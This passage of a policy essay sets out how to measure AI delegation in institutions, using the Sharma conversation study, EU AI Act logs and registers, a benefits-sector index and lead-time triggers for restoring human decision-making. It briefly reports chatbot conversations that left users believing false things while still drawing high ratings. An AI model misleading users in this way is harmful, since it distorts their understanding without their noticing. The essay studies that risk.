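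The results by subject support the LessWrong objection. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of conversations, but fewer than 1 percent of these had moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A delegation index would probably rank software near the top because AI does so much work there, but this measure ranks it near the bottom.

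Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where there were signs that users had actually acted or made value judgements against their own values, perhaps because these signs often included regret. But ratings were still above average where users had come to believe something false. Self-reports would therefore be least reliable for people who don't know they have been misled.

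Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

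The study covers one company's consumer product. Because it looks at each conversation separately, it usually can't show whether someone followed the AI's advice. The classifier also makes mistakes, although more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

A larger difference from gradual disempowerment is how Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment. They ask whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it, whatever that situation is, so even a prisoner can be empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how many ways people have to influence institutions, and those could disappear without anyone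 having a misleading conversation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that institutions could drift away from what people want if the teams' work doesn't reflect their members' values. Consumer chats can't show whether that is happening at a benefits agency. A claimant there may never have used a chatbot. She may know exactly why the agency's system refused her and write an honest, accurate appeal in her own words. She would not be situationally disempowered, but if nobody who reads the appeal can change the decision, she has no influence over it.

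## Building a delegation index and deciding when to act on it

Efforts to track gradual disempowerment across the economy, culture and the state could start with the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with its share of major corporate decisions and the amount it spends without human supervision. For culture, they suggest how much widely consumed content AI produces and how much people form relationships with it. For the state, they suggest AI's role in legal processes and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still follow it.

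### Which proposed measures people could compute today

Legislation is the easiest to measure because laws are public. A researcher could count the words, exceptions and cross-references in every law a parliament passes. But laws were growing longer before AI, so a rise would be hard to interpret.

AI-generated content has recently become easier to count in the EU, because providers of generative AI must mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it. The duty has covered new systems since August 2, 2026, and those already on the market since December 2. A researcher could now count how many of each month's thousand most-watched videos carry the mark. The count would be a minimum, since people can remove the marks.

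AI's share of GDP is harder to measure, because national accounts don't separate it from other income. Spending on AI, the obvious substitute, can fall while firms delegate more. Suppose the grocery wholesaler replaces buyers who cost $400,000 a year with an AI system that costs $60,000. A year later the system's price falls to $30,000, and the firm lets it set selling prices too. The firm now spends half as much on AI, although AI makes more of its decisions.

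Nobody records who makes major corporate decisions, but American listed companies must report important events, such as a large acquisition, within four business days. A researcher could sample those filings and ask each company who first proposed the deal and what AI contributed. Some directors couldn't answer because they wouldn't know how much of their briefing AI had written. Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure, since purchasing software usually records who approved each payment.

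A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather indicators like these alongside news about gradual disempowerment. Such a dashboard may help people notice a trend, but nobody has to act when an indicator rises.

Moon and Boudreaux come closer to a plan for action. They want governments and organisations to track over many years how many people belong to the groups that can settle a decision, and they suggest that the US standards agency, NIST, could make this one of its measures of AI risk. They propose minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, but they don't specify the levels, which they expect to differ by field. They also ask organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

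In RAND's interview, Boudreaux adds the scope of an AI system's authority, meaning whether it handles one task or many. The planned agency audits would cover each new model as it comes out, but they would also have to cover changes in permissions, like those in Utah's acne pilot.

### Where the figures would come from

AI developers' logs are the fastest and cheapest source, because the developers already keep them. Their main gap is that they don't show the total amount of work, which includes work people do without AI. To fill it, a developer could give each customer a monthly count of the cases its system handled, and the customer could divide that by its own total. The customer could do this in a spreadsheet without telling the developer anything new.

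A government could instead require a record of how each decision was made. A benefits agency, for example, would add one field to its case files showing whether a person decided, a person approved an AI draft, AI decided alone, or fixed rules determined the outcome. Software could fill it in. Most of the cost would come from changing old computer systems and checking the entries, and the Digital Services Act database shows how unreliable such labels are when nobody checks them.

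Statistical offices could survey organisations that keep no such records. Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. It would be better to ask about a specific decision, such as "How many refund requests did you settle last month, and in how many did no employee see the case first?" Many firms would have to guess, and the person filling in the form may not work with refunds.

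The most trustworthy source is an audit, in which somebody reads a random sample of case files and works out whether a person or an AI decided each one. If AI decided 30 percent of all cases, a sample of 400 files would give an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points of that figure 95 percent of the time. At an hour per file, that takes one auditor ten weeks. The difference between two such samples is uncertain by about 6 points, so audits of this size can't detect a small monthly rise. The compulsory records would supply the monthly figures, and audits could check a random sample of those records.

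### What the EU's AI Act would provide

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, seems to provide a ready-made source of data for the index. It requires suppliers to build logging into high-risk AI systems and register them, including systems that assess benefit claims, score borrowers or rank job applicants.

*Article 12* of the Act requires such systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, and who verified the result. No such list applies to a benefits system, so it might comply with logs that don't show whether a clerk changed its draft.

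According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Unless another law requires longer, an agency could delete January's logs in August, before anyone compiling annual figures asked for them. Only users who identify people from recordings, mainly the police, must send the authorities a yearly report on their use.

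The EU's register of high-risk AI systems would yield even less. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires suppliers to register their systems and public bodies to register their use of them. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and those on critical infrastructure go into national registers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that private users don't have to register. So if forty banks bought the same credit-scoring system, the EU register would contain one entry, from the supplier, even though the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

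An entry also doesn't show how much the users have delegated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, suppliers provide information such as the system's purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. Public bodies add summaries of their impact assessments. Nobody has to state how many decisions the system makes or how many of them a person reviews.

The rules on logging and on users' obligations will also apply later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The amendment didn't postpone the article on registration, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general starting date unchanged. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone has to register one before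 December 2027.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules until their designs change significantly. For example, if a supplier sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system before the new date, that copy and all later ones of the same design are exempt. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. A statistic based on the Act's logs would therefore rise between 2027 and 2030 partly because more systems had come under the rules.

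Adding a log field that records who settled each case should cost little compared with complying with the rest of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A supplier already spending that much on documentation and testing could add the field with little extra work.

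### A minimal index for one sector

A country's benefits agencies would be a good place to start, because they already keep a file for every claim. A minimal index would need only three figures for each kind of decision:

- the delegation share, counted monthly as the percentage of claims that AI settles alone;
- the share of planted errors that clerks catch in the AI drafts they approve;
- the restore time, meaning how long staff take in a drill to reach 90 percent of their normal output without AI, at their normal error rate.

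Each figure covers a weakness in the others. An agency can lower its delegation share by having clerks approve everything, but this will not raise its catch rate. An agency with attentive clerks may still be unable to run without AI if they have only ever corrected drafts. It may also pass its drills easily while nobody notices the mistakes the AI makes every day.

Here is an invented example for a sector with three kinds of decision. The last column is the context for the restore time.

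| | Decisions a year | AI settles alone | Planted errors caught | Restore time | How long claimants can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing support | 600,000 | 30% | 40% | 5 days | 14 days |
| Pension top-ups | 390,000 | 10% | 85% | 2 days | 30 days |
| Emergency payments | 10,000 | 100% | no reviewers | 12 days | 1 day |

The sector has fully delegated its emergency payments to AI, and if the AI fails, people with no money for food will wait almost two weeks. A minister who saw only the averages would probably not worry, because across all one million decisions AI settles 22.9 percent alone and the restore time is about four days. When the agencies handed over the emergency payments, the average share rose by only one point, from 21.9 to 22.9 percent.

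Reporting the maximum would expose the problem, since the highest share is 100 percent, but the maximum soon stops being informative. If the index also included changes of address, which AI might have handled alone for years, the maximum would have reached 100 percent before anyone delegated emergency payments to AI, and stayed there. The maximum also overstates delegation when the shares are estimated from small samples. Suppose there are ten kinds of decision and AI settles exactly 30 percent of each. If auditors check 100 files of each kind, some estimates will be too high and others too low by chance, and the highest of the ten will be about 37 percent on average.

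It is better to publish the whole profile, with one line for each kind of decision, but a long profile lets an agency emphasize its best lines. A headline figure could prevent this if it counted failures instead of averaging them. It could count the people who depend on a service whose restore time is longer than they can wait. In the example, that would be everyone who needs emergency payments.

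### The lead-time sum

A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to work. Data arrives late and a response takes time, and organisations go on delegating throughout. If the share grows steadily, the sum is:

trigger level = danger level − monthly growth × (age of the data + time the response takes, in months)

The fastest well-documented rise in delegation is on GitHub, where the share of pull requests drafted by AI agents went from 17 to 40 percent in six months, or about 3.8 points a month. Suppose delegation in a benefits sector rose at that speed, the available figures were three months old, and a response such as hiring and training caseworkers took twelve months. The share would rise by about 57 points in those fifteen months. To keep it from passing 80 percent, the government would have to act when its latest report, if accurate, put the share at 23 percent. If the danger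 level were 50 percent instead, the trigger would be minus 7 percent, meaning the government would have to act before any delegation began.

Benefits agencies may well move more slowly than programmers. The share of OECD firms that use AI rose by 6 points in 2025, or half a point a month, though this is adoption and not delegation. The gap between the trigger and the danger level depends heavily on the pace:

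| Age of data | Response time | Gap at 3.8 points a month | Gap at 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 57 points | 7.5 points |
| 1 month | 12 months | 49 points | 6.5 points |
| 3 months | 3 months | 23 points | 3 points |
| 1 month | 3 months | 15 points | 2 points |

At the faster pace, getting the data two months sooner gains about 8 points, while cutting the response time from twelve months to three gains 34. A government that wants a usable trigger should therefore put most of its effort into preparing the response in advance, by drafting the law, listing former caseworkers who are willing to return, and setting up a budget that needs no new vote.

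Growth is also unlikely to be steady. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people are left to adopt them. The standard version is the logistic curve:

share after t months = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here r sets the speed and m is the month in which the share reaches 50 percent. The curve that passes through 17 percent in March and 40 percent in September has an r of about 0.197 and reaches 50 percent in November. The share grows by 2.8 points a month at 17 percent and by 4.9 points a month at 50 percent. On this curve, a government that wanted fifteen months' notice before the share reached 80 percent would have to act at 17 percent. Acting at 23 percent, as the straight line suggested, would have been too late.

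Two figures can't establish which curve is right, because they would also fit an S-curve that levels off at 50 percent. In that case the share would never reach 80 percent, and the government would have acted unnecessarily. Telling these curves apart takes several more readings, and by then the share may have risen much further.

### Choosing a danger level

The lead-time calculation needs a danger level, and nobody knows what that level is. If a government announced 50 or 80 percent, the choice would be arbitrary. Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds at which people lose critical influence as a question for research. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists thresholds among the things researchers still have to work out.

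For a single agency, it might be possible to derive a limit from something measurable. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and needs 40 caseworkers who could keep essential payments going without AI. If each of them has to decide 300 claims a year to stay in practice, people must decide at least 12,000 claims between them. The limit on delegation is then:

1 − (40 × 300) ÷ 100,000 = 88 percent

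If delegation grew at the pace of the GitHub figures, the trigger would be 31 percent. The number of claims a caseworker needs to stay in practice is a guess here, but an agency could find out by testing people who had done different amounts of casework. The mix of claims would also matter, because if people decided 12,000 simple claims and AI took all the difficult ones, the caseworkers would get no practice at difficult claims. The Polish colonoscopy results are also a reason for caution.

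This method sets a limit only for fallback capacity. It doesn't determine how many of a country's decisions people must make to keep their influence over the state. That number depends on which decisions they are and what voters want to keep for themselves, so a parliament would have to choose it as a political matter, much as it chooses a voting age.

### False alarms

Some delegation that reaches a trigger level will benefit people. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year could expect to miss about 140 more cancers a year if it switched its AI off because the delegation share had reached a limit.

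A trigger could, however, require steps short of switching off the AI. A low-level trigger could require an unannounced drill and a round of planted errors, which take some staff time but do little harm if the alarm is false. A higher-level one could require the agency to hire and train people. Only an agency that failed those tests would have to take decisions back from AI. The screening programme could then keep its AI while making sure that enough radiologists could still read scans without it.

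This design also makes it less of a problem that the danger level is unknown. If the first response takes little effort, a government can set the first trigger low and accept that most alarms will be false. The more demanding response then depends on the catch rate and restore time, which are more closely related to the harm than the share is. But drills and tests take months to arrange, and the lead-time total should include those months.

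### Relabelling decisions to stay under a limit

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A limit on delegation would be easy to evade. Suppose the agency with 100,000 claims lets AI settle 60,000 of them alone, and a new law sets the limit at 50 percent. The agency could comply for the year by having a clerk approve 10,000 of those claims without reading them, which would take about fourteen hours at five seconds each.

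A decision should count as human only to the extent that the person would have caught an error. If an agency tests a clerk by planting errors among 10,000 AI decisions and the clerk approves them all, they should still count as AI decisions. Agencies will then have a reason to cheat on the test, for instance by warning clerks that it is coming, so someone outside the agency should run it.

An organisation could also lower its delegation share by adding human decisions that don't matter, for example by having clerks record every approved change of address as a separate decision. Fixing the list of decisions to count in advance prevents this, as long as the organisation doesn't write the list.

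Lawmakers have already had to deal with relabelling under the AI Act. A supplier can conclude that its system falls within one of the Act's listed uses but isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the system. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop that requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but they shortened the registration entry. The entry still names the condition the supplier relies on, but no longer summarises the supplier's reasons. An outsider can therefore see that a supplier has claimed an exemption, but would have to ask an authority to find out whether the claim was reasonable.

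### Pressure against acting

A firm that obeys a trigger may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a disadvantage against those that hand more control to AI. If our wholesaler had to keep its purchasing staff while a rival let AI do all the buying, the rival could charge less. Applying the trigger to every wholesaler in the country would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones. Benefits agencies don't have competitors in this sense, but finance ministries may still press them to cut staff costs.

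The delay to the AI Act shows that a commitment may not hold even after it becomes law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the change was described in terms of simplification, lighter burdens and Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment mostly just extended deadlines. But industry pressure was probably not the only cause of the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest. Companies could fairly say that they didn't yet know how to comply.

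A delegation trigger could fail in the same way. If the government hasn't trained the auditors or settled what counts as a decision by the time the share reaches the limit, an agency will have a good excuse to ask for another year. If the share grows steadily by 3.8 points a month, it will rise about 46 points in that year.

As AI use grows, people who profit from it will also have more money to spend on opposing limits. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* argues that this is already happening, and that people are turning their economic interest in AI into political influence without help from AI lobbyists. That is a reason to pass the law while the delegation share is still low and fewer businesses depend on a high one.

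### Delegation figures beside capability tests

Given these difficulties, a government might prefer to watch capability alone. The best argument for this is the lead-time sum. When delegation grows quickly, the delegation trigger can fall below zero, whereas a test can show that AI can settle emergency claims before any agency has bought it. Testing is also cheaper, because there are only a few leading developers but many thousands of organisations that might delegate. Agencies also can't lower a model's test score by adding a clerk's click to the process.

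But a capability trigger doesn't identify where to act. Once models can settle most benefit claims, it goes off for every agency in the country, including those whose staff still decide every claim. It also doesn't show whether the response is working. If an agency hires fifty caseworkers and moves half its claims from AI back to staff, its delegation share falls and its restore time probably does too, but the models' scores stay the same. A capability trigger would also have missed Robodebt, which needed no new capability.

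The two kinds of measure work better together because a capability result can prompt preparation that shortens the response. Suppose tests show that AI can settle emergency claims. The government could then require every agency that handles them to write a fallback plan, find reserve staff and run a drill before delegating any of them. If that preparation cut the response time from twelve months to three, the gap in the lead-time calculation would shrink from 57 points to 23. It would then be possible to guard against a danger level of 50 percent, which it wasn't before, by setting the trigger at 27 percent.

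The government could use the delegation share to identify which agencies had reached that point. It would have to start collecting the figures before an alarm, because calculating the monthly growth in the sum requires earlier readings.
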